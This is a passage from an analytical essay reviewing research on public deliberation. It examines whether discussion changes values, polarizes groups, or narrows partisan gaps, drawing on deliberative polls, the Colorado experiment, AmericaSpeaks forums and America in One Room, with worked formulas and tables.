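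Respondents' values are easier to see in their answers about leeway. Before the session, between 57 and 71 per cent of respondents, depending on the study, would let a relative overrule them to at least some extent. Deliberation raised this willingness on two of the studies that day and on two a month later, but only the lumbar puncture study showed an increase both times. In written comments, people who granted leeway mostly gave practical reasons, such as that their relative might have better information by then. People who refused tended to appeal to principle, and one wrote that "the choices I make about my fate are mine". A change of answer could therefore have come from a different prediction about the circumstances or from a change in values.

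Other researchers have tried to measure public spirit by comparing answers to different questions. *The Effectiveness of Adaptations for Online Remote Public Deliberation Across Three Continents* assesses whether participants adopt a societal perspective, using a pair of questions adapted from a study by Raymond De Vries, a co-author of the Michigan trial, and colleagues. In De Vries's study, 54 per cent of participants would let a surrogate enrol them in gene-transfer research, but only 41 per cent would enrol a loved one. Even if this gap reflects public spirit, measuring it only once, after the event, cannot show that the event produced it. In the Michigan trial, people were already more willing to volunteer themselves than their relatives before anyone had deliberated.

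### Judging moral dilemmas

Artificial dilemmas make it easier to separate changes in values from changes in factual beliefs. In a typical case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes one man into its path. Participants are told exactly what will happen either way, so discussion can teach them little about the facts. If they change their answers after discussion, a change in values is a more plausible explanation than it was for electricity or dementia research.

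Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2021), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, compared the judgments people made alone with those they agreed on in groups. In this research, a utilitarian judgment accepts harm to a few in order to save more. According to the highlights quoted in Marginal Revolution's post of the same title (2021), the groups' verdicts were more utilitarian. But the discussion did not change what people thought individually, and they had consented to a verdict they did not necessarily share.

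Of these studies, this one comes closest to holding beliefs fixed, and it found no change in private moral judgment. Anyone who looked only at the verdicts would have concluded that discussion had made people more utilitarian. The study may have missed a change, though, and trolley problems are very unlike the decisions most people face.

Even if people's private answers had changed, their values might not have. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* points out that in these dilemmas, the option with the best outcome is to act and the option that respects moral norms is to do nothing. A group that had only become less reluctant to act would therefore look more utilitarian. Keshmirian and colleagues also found that groups felt less stress than individuals after judging the dilemmas, which might make harmful action easier to accept without anyone caring more about the five people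 on the track. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, have since looked for the same shift toward utilitarian judgments in groups of large language models.

### Do preferences come into line with values?

Deliberation could also improve people's opinions without changing their values. The political scientists Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek argue that its main achievement is to bring people's policy preferences into line with their values and beliefs. Somebody who cares about a forest may support a road through it because a campaign has presented the road as the way to save the forest. After enough discussion, she sees that the road would damage the forest and drops her support.

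Their measure, intersubjective rationality, compares people in pairs. Each participant sorts statements about values and beliefs by how much they agree with them, and separately ranks the policy options. The researcher then calculates two correlations for every pair, one between their sortings of the statements and one between their rankings of the options. If the pairs who agree on the statements are also the pairs who agree on the options, the group is consistent.

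One common correlation for rankings is Spearman's:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of options, d is the difference between the ranks that two people give to the same option, and Σ means adding up the squared differences. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite ones give −1. Suppose Ann ranks four options 1, 2, 3, 4 and Ben ranks them 4, 2, 3, 1. The differences are 3, 0, 0 and 3, their squares add up to 18, and ρ is −0.8. If Ann and Ben sorted the statements alike, with a correlation of 0.7, then, oddly, they share the same concerns but want nearly opposite policies. Suppose that after deliberating Ben ranks the options 1, 2, 4, 3. The squared differences now add up to 2 and ρ rises to 0.8, even though Ben's values and beliefs could have stayed the same.

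This measure is attractive because researchers can calculate it, unlike the distance to a full-consideration attitude. But Ben could also raise the correlation by adjusting his professed values to suit a policy he had already chosen, which is rationalization, the opposite of what Niemeyer and Dryzek have in mind. Committed partisans might also score well because they have absorbed their values and policies together from their party.

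The measure also lowers a group's score when members agree on a policy for different reasons, which is a legitimate kind of agreement. For example, a rancher may want wind turbines for the rent and an environmentalist may want them for the climate. The result depends on which statements the researcher puts on the list. A jury of twelve makes 66 pairs, but they come from only twelve people, so they hold less information than 66 independent observations would.

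Deliberative polls provide a related test with larger samples. Fishkin and Luskin report that participants' values and beliefs usually predict their policy attitudes better after deliberation than before. They measure this with adjusted R², the share of the variation in policy attitudes that values and beliefs account for, corrected for the number of predictors. The increase fits Niemeyer and Dryzek's claim, but it would also occur if participants simply answered more carefully the second time, since random answers are hard to predict.

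People can become more consistent without coming to agree. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) examined whether participants' rankings fit a common left-to-right order. Suppose the options are low, medium and high spending. Someone who most wants high spending should prefer medium to low, so a ranking of high, low, medium doesn't fit the order. The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit one such order. Deliberation tended to raise this share, and Fishkin and Luskin add that the increase came mainly from the participants who ended up best informed. These participants had come to see the choice in the same terms but still wanted different options, as one would expect if people with different values had each worked out more clearly what those values required.

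### How much of the change is a change in values?

Nobody can give a defensible percentage for how much of a change in support comes from values, and better questionnaires would only partly help. Suppose the man facing the surcharge both learns that wind power does more for the air than he thought and comes to care more about clean air relative to bills. His support becomes (0.6 × 1.0) + (0.4 × −0.5) = 0.4, a rise of 0.5. The new belief alone would have raised it by 0.2, and the new weights alone would also have raised it by 0.2. The remaining 0.1 comes from the two changes together, because the new fact matters more to someone who now cares more about air. Even with every number known, values account for 40 per cent of the rise if that 0.1 is attributed to beliefs and 60 per cent if it is attributed to values.

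Changes in belief are well established. Changes in how people trade one goal against another are likely, given the Texas questions about cost and perhaps the Michigan trial, although beliefs that nobody measured could explain much of both results. There is no good evidence that a weekend of deliberation gives people new ultimate values. In the dilemmas, where researchers kept the facts fixed, people's private judgments stayed the same.

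Deeper changes in values may not show up in a short event. A more direct test would give participants a general values questionnaire before the event, just after it and a year later. One example is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's questionnaire, which covers values such as security, tradition and concern for others. Researchers would also need to ask what participants expected each policy to do, and ask a control group the same questions. If value scores changed while expectations held steady, it would be much harder to attribute the change to new beliefs about the policies.

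Organizers might not welcome that result, because participants whose values have changed are arguably no longer representative of the wider public, as Involve's *The impact of deliberation on empathy and common interest* notes. If a weekend of deliberation only corrects mistakes about prisons or power plants, organizers can claim that it reveals what everybody else would think if they knew more. Once it changes what people care about, they must also argue that the rest of the public would change in the same way, and that the new values are better than the old ones.

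## Does discussion drive groups to extremes or make their members alike?

The claim that a weekend of discussion reveals what everybody else would think also fails if discussion moves people for reasons unrelated to the arguments. A participant may adopt her neighbours' view because she wants them to like her, or because they do most of the talking. Researchers have looked for signs of this in three kinds of change. In *group polarization*, the group's average view moves further toward the extreme it already leaned to. In *homogenization*, the views within the group become less spread out. In *domination*, as the term is used here, the group's average view moves toward the initial views of its socially advantaged members, such as men or people with more education.

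Good reasoning can produce all of these too. A group that leans slightly toward approving a vaccine and then learns that it is safe should end up more favourable and more united. A shift in one group therefore doesn't show whether its reasoning was good or bad, and the useful evidence is the pattern across many groups and issues. If most groups moved toward extremes whatever they discussed, longer reflection might move people even further.

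### The law of group polarization

In 1961 J. A. F. Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that groups were less cautious than their members, contrary to the usual assumption at the time. He gave male graduate students twelve problems, such as whether a man with a secure job for life should join a new company with an uncertain future. For that problem, the students had to state the minimum probability of the company being financially sound that would justify taking the job. Each student answered alone, then the group reached a unanimous answer, and then each student answered again in private.

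Twelve of the thirteen groups chose more risk than their members had chosen at first. Of the private answers, 39 per cent moved toward risk, 16 per cent moved toward caution and the rest didn't change. Later experiments produced shifts toward caution on other problems, such as whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain. Groups moved further toward the side they started on, whether risk or caution, and those that leaned further at the start moved more.

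Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar then at the University of Chicago, generalized from results like these in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999). He argued that discussion tends to move a group toward a more extreme position in the direction its members already leaned. "Extreme" is relative to where the group started, so mild opponents of the minimum wage who become firm opponents have polarized, though few people would call them extremists. Experimenters had found the effect in several countries and on subjects as different as feminism, foreign aid and how far below sea level Sodom lay.

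Sunstein gives two main explanations. One is that the group has a limited pool of arguments. Suppose there are six good arguments for a gun-control law and six against, and each supporter knows three for and one against. If five mild supporters meet, they may together know all six arguments in favour but only one or two against, so each hears up to three new arguments for her own side and at most one for the other. She can weigh everything she hears fairly and still end up further from the centre.

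The other explanation is social comparison. People want others to think well of them, and they have some idea of how they compare. Someone who thinks he is bolder than average may find that the others in his group are just as bold, and then take a bolder position to stay ahead of them. If several members do this, the group's average shifts. Conformity alone would not shift it, because people who only copied one another would gather around the existing average.

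These explanations suggest different remedies. Supplying the missing arguments should help if the pool of arguments is the problem, but it would do little if people are competing to look bold. Sunstein conceded that Fishkin's groups do not polarize, "at least not systematically", and he credited the setting, in which the organizers supply materials with competing claims. His law therefore did not predict that every kind of discussion polarizes. He also thought groups should contain a mixture of views, which deliberative polls try to arrange.

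### Like-minded groups in Colorado

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day*, tested the law of group polarization on political questions. They had 63 people from two Colorado cities discuss civil unions for gay couples, affirmative action and global warming in small groups. People from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, met in separate groups. The liberals became more liberal on all three subjects and the conservatives more conservative. In the working paper, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie add that the two cities became significantly more divided while opinion within the groups became less diverse.

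The participants in Colorado seem to have changed their minds, not just what they said in front of one another. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), a later account by the same researchers, reports that even their anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike. In Solomon Asch's experiments, by contrast, people often said what they did not believe. Asked which of three lines matched another in length, they almost never got it wrong alone, but they erred 37 per cent of the time after hearing the rest of a group give an obviously false answer. Sunstein notes that they made far fewer errors when they could answer privately.

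Discussion of the same issues moved the two cities in opposite directions, which makes it harder to treat the outcome of a discussion as a guide to full-consideration attitudes. If the cities' values differ, both could still have moved closer to their own full-consideration attitudes. That explanation is more plausible for civil unions than for global warming, where much depends on facts that are the same in both places.

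However, the experiment had only 63 participants. All the groups were like-minded, so it cannot show what a mixed group would have done under the same conditions.

### Measuring the effects in twenty-one polls

In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for polarization, homogenization and domination in 21 deliberative polls, including the one in Manchester and the first three in Texas. Eleven were in the United States, five in Britain, two across the European Union, and one each in China, Australia and Bulgaria. The 5,736 participants met in 372 small groups, and the questionnaires covered 139 policy issues. The researchers calculated each measure for every small group on every issue in its poll, which gave them 2,601 group-issue pairs.

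Attitudes run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. For one group on one issue, let m₁ and m₂ be the average attitude before and after the event, and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the members' attitudes are. The measures are

H = s₁ − s₂

P = (m₂ − m₁) × S

D = (m₂ − m₁) × R

Homogenization, H, is positive when the spread falls. For polarization, P, the term S is 1 if the group starts above 0.5 and −1 if it starts below. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore scores +0.1, as does one that goes from 0.4 to 0.3. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.5 scores −0.1, which Luskin and colleagues call moderation. For domination, D, the term R is 1 if the advantaged members start above the group's average and −1 if they start below it, so D is positive when the whole group moves in their direction.

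Under the definition of P, a group that moves from 0.6 to 0.1 counts as moderating, even though it ends up much nearer to an extreme than it began. Changes that large are very rare in the data.

Luskin and colleagues illustrate the scale with an imaginary group of twenty. Four members start at 0.6, and two start at each of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.245. If one person moves from 0.2 to 0.3 and another moves from 1 to 0.9, the average stays the same, the standard deviation falls to 0.230, and H is 0.015. In the polarization example, five people in a group of twenty with the same starting average each move down by 0.1, so the average falls to 0.575 and P is −0.025. Both changes are slightly larger than the average change in the real groups.

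| Measure | Average across all pairs | Share of pairs above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization (H) | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization (P) | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men (D) | 0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated (D) | −0.013 | 44.7% |
| Domination by people with higher incomes (D) | 0.000 | 48.5% |
| Domination by people with all three advantages (D) | −0.015 | 46.6% |

Views became slightly more alike, and averages moved slightly toward the middle. Most of the average effects, though not the one for income, are statistically significant, but with so many pairs even tiny effects can be. They are far too small to support the idea that discussion routinely pushes groups to extremes or makes their members think the same. Homogenization and polarization were also less closely correlated than Sunstein's account would suggest. The correlation was 0.358, so variation in one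 accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in the other.

People did change their opinions, even though the averages are small. The average net change, ignoring its direction, was 0.092, and the average gross change was 0.203. Luskin and colleagues illustrate this with a five-point question on which 20 per cent of participants move from neutral to "agree", 20 per cent from neutral to "strongly agree", and 24 per cent from "disagree" to "strongly disagree". Nearly two thirds of the participants in this example change their answers, yet the net change is 0.09 and the gross change is 0.21.

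### What an average near zero can hide

The published figures suggest that the average is near zero because many groups polarized while others moved the opposite way, not because almost no groups polarized. Ignoring its sign, P is the same size as the group's net change, so its average size must be about 0.092. If the average with signs is −0.022, then movement away from the nearer extreme accounts for about 0.057 of that 0.092, and movement toward it for about 0.035. The 45 per cent of pairs that polarized must therefore have moved toward the nearer extreme by nearly 0.08 on average, about a third of a step on a five-point question.

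Some of that movement is noise. If individual answers changed by 0.2 on average in random directions, the changes would not fully cancel in a group of about fifteen, the size of these groups, and the group's average would typically move by about 0.05. So there is less real polarization among these groups than 0.08 suggests, but nobody can tell from the totals how much less.

Noise could also explain the slight tilt toward moderation. Suppose a group's true average is 0.5, but a few careless answers put it at 0.53 on the first survey. If the errors are different the second time, the average will probably fall back toward 0.5, and the group will seem to have moderated when nobody has changed their mind. A drop in noise could explain the homogenization too. If participants take the questions more seriously after the event, they will give fewer random answers, which reduces the spread of the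 group's answers without any pressure to agree.

These doubts apply to the small departures from zero and do little to weaken the main finding. If Sunstein's law held for deliberative polls as it seems to have held in Colorado, well over half of the pairs should have polarized, and this kind of noise would not have hidden that.

### Does deliberation undo the effects of everyday life?

Luskin and colleagues go further and argue that good deliberation should produce this pattern. They first argue that ordinary life distorts opinion. Living among like-minded people or following one side's media can push views toward the extremes. Inattention keeps views near the middle, because people who have not followed an issue tend to give neutral answers.

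Suppose Tom, who gets all his news about immigration from one channel, starts the weekend at 0.9 but would be at 0.7 on full consideration. Ruth, who has never thought about her local airport's future, starts at 0.55 but would be at 0.8 on full consideration. If both weigh the arguments well, Tom will moderate and Ruth will move toward an extreme. If such cases are about equally common, roughly half of all groups should polarize and half should moderate. Luskin and colleagues suggest that slightly more groups moderate because the forces pushing people outward, toward the extremes, are currently a little stronger.

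They contrast this with social dynamics, by which they mean seeking approval, avoiding disagreement and deferring to confident speakers. These should produce homogenization, polarization and domination in most groups. They therefore take results near one half as a sign that participants were mostly weighing the merits.

The argument can be tested to some extent, since a poll in which 80 per cent of groups polarized would have counted against it. But a result near one half has other possible causes. Social pressure could be polarizing groups on some issues while newly learned facts moderate them on others. And because A\* can't be observed, nobody can check whether the groups that moved toward an extreme were like Ruth or like the liberals in Boulder. Small departures from one half don't test the argument, because Luskin and colleagues could also explain a slight excess of polarization by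 supposing that inattention was the stronger force.

A sharper test would sort the 139 issues by how much attention people had paid to them before the event. If the account is right, groups should mostly moderate on familiar partisan issues and mostly polarize on obscure ones. The topics vary enough to try this, ranging from American presidential elections to sharing tax revenue among towns around New Haven. Luskin and colleagues leave open what explains the variation across groups and issues.

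Fishkin and Luskin have worked on deliberative polls together since the 1990s, so both have a stake in the answer. Others can check their calculations because they have published the data. Their stake matters more for the interpretation, where readers have to judge whether the lack of a pattern is evidence of good reasoning.

### Who moves toward whom

The domination figures look reassuring, but D measures only where the group as a whole ends up. It can be written as

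D = d × Mᵈ + (1 − d) × Mᵃ

where d is the proportion of the group who are disadvantaged, Mᵈ is how far they move toward the advantaged members' starting view, and Mᵃ is how far the advantaged members move in that same direction. Mᵃ is negative when the advantaged move toward everyone else.

Luskin and colleagues give an example in which a fifth of the group is disadvantaged. These members move 0.4 toward the advantaged, who move 0.2 toward them. D is then (0.2 × 0.4) − (0.8 × 0.2) = −0.08, which counts as the opposite of domination, even though the disadvantaged moved twice as far. Detecting unequal influence therefore requires looking at the two movements separately.

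| Advantage | Disadvantaged members' move toward the advantaged | Advantaged members' move toward the disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|
| Being male | 0.027 | 0.033 |
| More education | 0.023 | 0.057 |
| Higher income | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| All three | 0.066 | 0.031 |

Men moved slightly further toward women than women moved toward men, and the better educated moved more than twice as far as the less educated. Critics of deliberation feared the opposite. These results fit Alice Siu's finding, which Luskin and colleagues cite, that advantaged and disadvantaged participants speak for about the same length of time.

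Part of the apparent convergence is probably due to random variation in people's answers. If men and women in a group hold the same view on average, this variation may still put the men at 0.53 and the women at 0.47 on the first survey. Both will tend to be back near 0.5 on the second, as if each had persuaded the other. But this cannot easily explain why the better educated moved so much further than the less educated. The better educated would need to have given noisier first answers, and one would expect the opposite.

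The last row is more worrying. People who lacked at least one of the three advantages moved twice as far toward those who had them all as those people moved toward them. But the numbers are hard to reconcile. About four fifths of participants lacked at least one advantage, so their move of 0.066 should have shifted the whole group's average about 0.05 toward the most advantaged. Instead, the reported average moved 0.015 away from them. Luskin and colleagues warn that the averages need not add up exactly, because the mix of people differs from group to group, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The row is therefore a poor basis for claims about influence in either direction.

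### Random seating in nineteen cities

The Colorado event and the deliberative polls differed in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of talking with like-minded people. A better opportunity came on 26 June 2010, when AmericaSpeaks, an organization that ran large public meetings, brought together nearly 3,000 people in 19 cities to discuss the federal budget deficit. These were apparently the forums that Dean Baker dismissed as propaganda. Organizers assigned people to tables at random by handing out shuffled, numbered cards at the door. Most tables had about ten people, so by chance some were mostly liberal, some mostly conservative and some mixed.

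Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, used surveys from 2,793 participants at 339 tables. Before and after the discussion, people rated six ways of cutting the deficit, including higher taxes on the rich and lower spending on defence. The researchers estimated each person's place on a left–right scale from the initial answers to four of these questions. They then asked how a person's shift along that scale depended on the people she happened to sit with. In simplified form, the model is

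shift to the right = aT + bT²

where T is the average starting position of the others at the table, with positive numbers for conservative tables. If b is zero, the effect of the company is a straight line. With a at 0.5, a conservative moves 0.5 to the right when T is 1 and 1.0 when T is 2. If b is 0.2, those shifts become 0.7 and 1.8, so each step toward a more conservative table has a bigger effect than the step before. Esterling and colleagues treated this acceleration among conservatives, and its mirror image among liberals, as evidence of group polarization.

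They did not find it. The estimate of a was large and statistically significant, while b was small and indistinguishable from zero for both camps. If anything, each additional like-minded person had less effect than the last. The result held when they repeated the analysis on a 2007 event about health care in California.

Esterling and colleagues conclude that their results contradict Sunstein's law. The data are strong, but the conclusion depends on defining polarization as an effect that accelerates. Sunstein says only that a group leaning right will move further right, not that the effect has to accelerate. Even if the effect is linear, a conservative at a very conservative table ends up further right than she would have at a mixed one. The study is good evidence against an accelerating effect, and also good evidence that people's conclusions depended on who they were seated with, even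 though everyone had the same reading material on the same day.

That dependence might come from the arguments people heard. People at a table with more conservatives probably hear more conservative arguments, and a fair-minded listener should be moved by a good argument that is new to her. Esterling and colleagues think it unlikely that participants were merely conforming, because they filled in the final survey privately. The Colorado results weaken that reasoning, since anonymous opinions shifted there too. Answering privately removes the need to pretend, but it doesn't undo any influence the group had on someone's thinking during the day.

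People at the same table also changed their minds together on particular proposals, in ways that their left–right positions did not explain. This happened to about the same degree among liberals, moderates and conservatives. Participants who found the discussion informative were more likely to move against their own side, with liberals moving toward cutting programmes and conservatives toward taxing the rich. That is encouraging, though people may call a discussion informative because it changed their minds, and the event invited them to look for ways to reduce the deficit.

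Sitting at a table with a wider spread of views did not clearly make participants more moderate. Liberals at such tables seemed to become slightly more liberal and conservatives seemed not to move, but the estimates are too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. AmericaSpeaks recruited participants through hundreds of local groups, so they were not a random sample of the public, and 22 per cent of those who filled in the first survey did not complete the second.

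### Which features of the design prevent polarization?

Group composition is the explanation with the best evidence. The Colorado groups were each like-minded, and they moved apart. The deliberative polls mixed people at random and showed no general tendency to polarize. AmericaSpeaks assigned seats by lottery, and the people seated together affected one another's final views.

Putting like-minded people together may not be enough to polarize them, however. Esterling and colleagues say that well-designed deliberation can protect small groups from polarizing. One of the studies they cite for this is a 2015 experiment by the Finnish researchers Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä on "enclave deliberation", meaning deliberation among people who already agree. If they are right, the way organizers run a discussion can make up for a lack of opposing views.

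It is much less clear what that something is. Briefing materials are the obvious candidate, since they introduce arguments that no participant would have thought of. Sunstein credited them in 1999, which is plausible, but none of these studies gave the booklet to some groups and withheld it from others. The effect of moderators is unclear for the same reason. The trials in Finland and Nepal found similar shifts with human and automated moderation, but they had no groups without moderation, so they can't show what moderators prevent.

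Luskin and colleagues suggest further reasons why deliberative polls might polarize less than other designs. Participants don't make a joint decision. Moderators also discourage them from announcing which policy they favour, and don't ask for shows of hands. Participants talk instead about what a policy would do and whether that would be good. This could weaken social comparison, because people can't easily compete over positions that nobody has stated. Luskin and colleagues offer these as likely explanations and acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on what individual features do.

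An experiment could separate the main explanations for polarization. Researchers would randomly assign people to like-minded or mixed groups and give half the groups of each kind a balanced booklet. If the booklet kept like-minded groups from polarizing, the limited pool of arguments would seem to be the main cause. If they polarized anyway, social comparison would seem more important, and better information would do little to prevent polarization.

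Random selection cannot make a group more varied than the population it comes from, and this limit matters more for values than for budgets. Luskin and colleagues point out that a random sample should on average be as varied as its population. On a question that divides the public, people at every table will probably hear both sides. In a society where nearly all citizens accepted slavery, a perfectly random sample of them would have been a like-minded group, and a committee of respected citizens would have written its booklet. Sunstein saw a version of this problem when he argued that nobody can say which views a group needs to include without first making some judgment about the question it will discuss.

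## Does discussion bring opposing camps closer?

When the public is divided, a discussion group drawn from it at random includes both camps. The distance between the two camps' average positions is called *partisan polarization*, and the average of the whole group can't show how it changes. If half the members start at 3 and half at 7, and discussion moves them to 1 and 9, the group's average stays at 5 while partisan polarization doubles from 4 points to 8.

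Fishkin and colleagues predicted that discussion would bring the parties closer at America in One Room, although there were good reasons to expect it to push them further apart. Psychologists have found that partisans look for flaws in arguments they dislike and accept the ones that suit them. But the psychologist Ziva Kunda had concluded that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to have to justify their judgments, and Fishkin and colleagues relied on her work. They also thought that many partisans had never heard the other side's case. To avoid reminding people of their loyalties, the organizers kept the words "Democrat", "Republican", "Trump" and "Obama" out of the briefing materials and, as far as possible, out of the discussion, according to Stanford University's *Could deliberative democracy depolarize America?*

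### Counting the gaps that narrowed

The test used the 26 proposals on which many Democrats and many Republicans had started at opposite ends of the scale. Stanford University reports that the parties moved closer on 22 of them, and significantly closer on 19. Other totals are also correct under different definitions of moving closer.

| What counts as moving closer | Proposals out of 26 |
|---|---|
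| The gap between the party averages shrank at all | 22 in the researchers' count, 23 from their published averages |
| The gap shrank by a statistically significant amount | 18 |
| As above, or both parties moved significantly and ended on the same side of the midpoint | 19 |
| As above, after subtracting the control group's change | 20 |

The third row depends on a debatable rule. Fishkin and colleagues count two parties as depolarized if they end up on the same side of an issue, even if they are no closer together. Parties that went from 4 and 6 to 5.5 and 10 would qualify, although the gap between them grew from 2 points to 4.5. In practice the rule matters little, because nine of the 26 pairs of averages ended on the same side, and in eight of those the gap also shrank significantly. The exception was rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. Republicans went from 4.24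 to 6.15 and Democrats from 7.16 to 8.56, so both ended up in favour, but the gap shrank only from 2.92 to 2.41.

Fishkin and colleagues also report that only one party depolarized on 21 proposals and both did on 5. That accounts for all 26 proposals, which seems to contradict the count of 22. Part of the explanation is that they count a proposal as one-sided depolarization if one party moves toward the midpoint, even when the other moves further from it and the gap grows. But on a proposal to tax capital gains like wages, neither party's average moved toward the midpoint, so they must have misclassified at least one proposal.

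Discussion brought the parties significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had been less divisive, though they may have had less distance to close on those 21.

### Both parties usually moved the same way

Although the gap shrank, the two sides mostly did not meet in the middle. The table gives average support on the scale from 0 to 10.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
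|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give aid to Central America | 7.45 → 7.19 | 3.77 → 4.73 | 3.68 → 2.46 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9 → 3.21 | 7.0 → 6.47 | 3.07 → 3.26 |

On refugees, Republicans moved 2.33 points against the proposal and Democrats, who already opposed it, moved another 0.91 points the same way, so the gap between them shrank by 1.42 points. Republicans moved past the midpoint between the parties' starting positions, about 5.2, and Democrats moved further away from it. Republican support fell from 65 to 34 per cent, while Democratic opposition rose from 58 to 75 per cent.

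The minimum wage shows the same pattern in the other direction, with both parties becoming less favourable and the gap narrowing because Democrats moved more. Some participants had pointed out that a single national wage would suit some regions better than others. On aid to Central America, the parties did move toward each other, though most of the shift came from Republicans.

The Republican and Democratic averages moved in the same direction on 19 of the 26 proposals, toward each other on 6 and apart on 1. Of the 23 gaps that shrank, Republicans made the larger move on 17 and Democrats on 6. The two groups seem to have responded to the same arguments, with the group that started further from where those arguments led moving more. Calling the weekend a compromise would therefore be misleading.

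The limits of the scale probably exaggerate this narrowing. Democrats started at 8.74 on continuing protection from deportation for people brought to the country illegally as children, so their average could rise by at most 1.26. Republicans started at 4.64 and could rise much further. If both parties had been persuaded equally, the gap would still have shrunk. The scale's limits can't explain the refugee result, since Democrats at 3.30 had plenty of room to move down.

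A shift by both camps in the same direction is more informative about where reflection leads than a compromise would have been. People can compromise out of politeness, without finding any argument convincing. When Democrats and Republicans both turn against the same proposal, some argument or experience has probably affected both. But the argument may not have been a good one, and a slanted booklet or expert panel would also move both parties in the same direction.

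The gap doesn't always shrink when both parties move in the same direction, either. Both became slightly less favourable to the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, but Republicans, who had opposed it from the start, moved more. On oil and gas, both became less favourable, and Democrats, who were the opponents there, moved more. Neither gap grew by a statistically significant amount, so the safest reading is that discussion left both gaps about the same size.

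### People who started at the ends of the scale

Fishkin and colleagues report that the most committed partisans moved closer on all 26 proposals. After the discussions, they compared the averages of Democrats and Republicans who had started at opposite extremes, 0 or 10.

Some narrowing was almost inevitable, so this result is less impressive than it sounds beside the results for whole parties. People at 0 or 10 can only stay there or move toward the other end of the scale, so a few careless answers would shrink the starting gap of 10 points without anyone changing their mind.

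The result can be misleading, as the Green New Deal shows. Republicans who started at 0 rose to an average of 0.89, and Democrats who started at 10 fell to 8.65, so it counts as one of the 26 successes. But the average for all Republicans fell, so other Republicans must have become more opposed, by enough to outweigh the rise among those who started at 0.

The control group helps test whether careless answers explain the narrowing, because people in it who start at the ends of the scale can also only move inward. Fishkin and colleagues report that the narrowing among the most committed was still significant on all 26 proposals after they accounted for the control group's change, so careless answers can't explain all of it.

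Much of the apparent convergence may happen without deliberation. *Beyond Polarization* reports data from two large online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta, each with a control group. The researchers measured how strongly people with higher starting answers tended to come down and people with lower ones to go up. On their scale, 0 means no such tendency, and people who answered at random both times would score about 0.71. In 2022 the typical score was 0.591 for participants and 0.582 for the control group. In 2023 it was 0.564 for participants and 0.526 for the control group. Most of the pull toward the average therefore occurred without deliberation. The score does not measure how far people moved, so participants could still have moved further than the control group.

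The difference between the two ends of the scale is better evidence that committed partisans changed their minds. Careless answers should draw both ends inward by roughly similar amounts. On refugees, Republicans who had started at 10 fell to 6.49, while Democrats who had started at 0 rose only to 0.73. On a government savings bond for every newborn child, Democrats who had started at 10 fell to 4.56, while Republicans who had started at 0 rose only to 0.39. In each case the large movement came from the camp whose side was losing support, and it is hard to see how careless answers would produce that pattern.

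The control group also rules out the news and the effect of answering the same questions twice as the main cause. The Dallas results are weaker evidence about partisans who declined to come, because the control group can't show how they would have responded.

### Warmer feelings toward the other party

Members of two parties can agree on policy and still dislike each other. Political scientists call this dislike *affective polarization*. They measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

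| Rating of the other party | Before | After | Change in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Democrats | 19.5 | 32.6 | −0.7 |
| By Republicans | 20.2 | 34.6 | −0.4 |

Ratings of people's own parties changed little. Ratings of the other party rose by about 14 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, after subtracting the control group's change. These are large effects, though both groups still rated the other party well below the neutral 50.

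The most likely explanation comes from Gordon Allport, an American psychologist who argued in 1954 that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice when the groups have equal status, share common goals and cooperate, and when an institution supports the contact. Agreeing on questions for the experts gave each small group a shared task that required cooperation. Fishkin and colleagues also point to a deliberative poll in Northern Ireland, after which Protestants and Catholics each saw the other community as more trustworthy and more open to reason.

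Partisans with the most extreme policy views warmed the most to the other party. Among the ten Republicans who had given extreme answers on at least 16 of the 26 proposals, the average rating of Democrats rose from 5 to 29. Among the 18 Republicans who had given no extreme answers, it rose from 33 to 43. Part of this difference probably reflects the first group's low starting point, since a rating of 5 can hardly fall. The breakdown also has no figures for the control group. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that meeting opponents makes the most committed people dislike them more.

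Warmer feelings may also have caused some of the change in policy views. A Republican who has come to like the Democrats at her table may give their arguments a fairer hearing, or she may agree with them to keep the peace. Only the first would move her toward the attitude she would hold after full consideration. The surveys can't show which happened, because they measured feelings and policy views at the same two points in time.

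### Who changes places with whom?

Party averages also don't show how individuals' opinions changed. Two camps could move closer because everybody shifts a little toward the centre, or because some members of each camp change sides. *Beyond Polarization* introduces a measure of the second kind of change, called *opinion mixing*, which tracks how much people change places relative to one another.

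Suppose four people rate a proposal before and after a discussion. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Before | After, order kept | After, order mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Joel | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Mina | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Omar | 9 | 7 | 4 |

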